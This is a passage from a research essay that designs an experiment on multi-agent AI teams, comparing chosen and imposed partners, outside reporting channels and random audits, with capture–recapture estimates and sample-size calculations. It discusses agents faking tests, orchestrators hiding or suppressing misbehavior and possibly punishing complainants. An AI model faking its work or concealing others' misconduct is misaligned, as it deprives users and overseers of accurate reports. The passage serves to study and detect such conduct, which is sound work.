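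Two language models may be too similar to serve as independent auditors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models judge which of two answers was better. Three leading models from different companies all made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The leading models' errors were almost unrelated to those of small open models, with a correlation of 0.07. For the online shop, the auditors could also use different methods, with one reading B's code and the other placing orders and checking whether the right data arrives.

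Choosing the second check's sample at random is safer still, because what it covers can't depend on what the first check found. Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025) draw such a sample from the whole population in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*. Similarly, a company could thoroughly check a random 96 of the 480 submissions its grader passed after the change. It should find about 16 fakes if the fall came from concealment and 4 if it came from suppression, provided the check recognizes every fake it examines. The company can also check old submissions, whose authors didn't know that anyone would look again.

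False accusations also distort capture–recapture estimates, because the method treats every reported case as real. If each auditor in the first example also accuses ten honest workers, with no worker accused by both, the lists grow to 60 and 50 while the overlap stays at 20, and the estimate rises from 100 fakes to 150.

### The missing experiment

With these tools, researchers could compare chosen and imposed partners directly. Workers would choose their own partners in some teams, work under informed assignment in others, and work under blind assignment in the rest. In half of the teams of each kind, workers could report misbehavior to someone outside the orchestrator's control, making six versions in all.

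Each team has eight workers that do a series of jobs in pairs. All of them see a short verdict on each teammate's past work, so the versions differ in who decides the pairings, not in what the workers know. Before each job, every worker names the partners it would refuse, and assigning it one of those partners counts as an override.

Two of the eight workers are known defectors with bad records. One follows a script and fakes its test in every job. Threats can't deter it, but its fakes serve as planted violations that show how much misbehavior the graders catch and how often partners report it. The other runs on a model that usually cheats when working alone, but it is free to stop cheating. The true rate of misbehavior comes from this second defector and the six ordinary workers.

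The researchers would need to measure the true rate of faking, the share of fakes that somebody reports or the orchestrator discloses to the user, and the share of jobs that pass hidden tests. The software in the Hierarchical Game, for example, recorded every broken promise, but nobody tested whether a manager would have reported them. The detection rate must also be able to rise or fall, unlike in Fukui's code reviews, where every group found an error.

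The three views make different predictions:

| View | True rate | Share detected | Jobs that work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice deters defection | Lowest with chosen partners, highest under blind assignment | Similar in all teams | Most with chosen partners, unless refusals leave jobs undone |
| A manager suppresses defection | At least as low under informed assignment as with chosen partners | At least as high under informed assignment | Most under informed assignment |
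| Hierarchy hides misbehavior | Similar in all teams | Lower under both kinds of assignment, especially with no outside channel | No more under assignment, whatever the orchestrator reports |

The outside channel is the best test of the third view. If hierarchy makes workers keep quiet, the channel should raise detection more in assigned teams than in teams that chose their partners. If it raises detection equally in both, workers were keeping quiet for some other reason. A working channel will also make a team look worse at first. If the true rate of misbehavior stays at 20% and detection recovers from 20% to 50%, the observed rate rises from 4% back to 10%.

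The channel could fail if the orchestrator can guess which worker complained and punish it. Chassang and Padró i Miquel analyze this problem in people in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014). They conclude that investigations shouldn't follow complaints too closely, and suggest getting people to complain first and increasing enforcement afterwards. Researchers could investigate some agent teams at random, so that an investigation wouldn't prove that anyone had complained.

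Misbehavior could become both rarer and better hidden. An orchestrator might cut the true rate of misbehavior from 20% to 12% while the share detected falls to a third, which gives an observed rate of 4%. If agents do best with partners they chose, a follow-up could impose one team's chosen pairs on another team. If the imposed pairs do just as well, the benefit came from which agents were paired rather than from letting them choose.

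### How many teams it would take

To have an 80% chance of telling a true rate of 20% from one of 10%, at the usual 5% significance level, the researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) / (0.2 − 0.1)² = 196

independent units in each arm, or roughly 200. Detection needs fewer. About 40 planted fakes per arm are enough to tell 50% caught from 20%. Testing whether the channel helps assigned teams more takes about twice as many units in each version as a single comparison of the same size, because it compares two differences.

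Two hundred agents are not 200 independent units if they work in teams. Cheating spreads between teammates, so a team with one cheat is likely to have several, and a few such teams could land in the same arm by chance. The formula that Hossain and colleagues use for judges gives a rough correction. If the behavior of any two of a team's n agents has a correlation of ρ, the team is worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

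independent agents. For the seven unscripted workers in each team, a correlation of 0.3 gives 7/2.8, or 2.5. Each arm would then need 80 teams. Nobody knows the correlation in advance, but 200 teams per arm would be enough even if all seven always behaved alike.

Teams that work on the same few tasks aren't fully independent either, since some tasks are easier to fake than others. Theodoro's runs reused a limited set of recorded sessions, and Theodoro estimates, with great uncertainty, that each run may have been worth only about a third of an independent one. Researchers should therefore use many tasks and give every arm the same ones.
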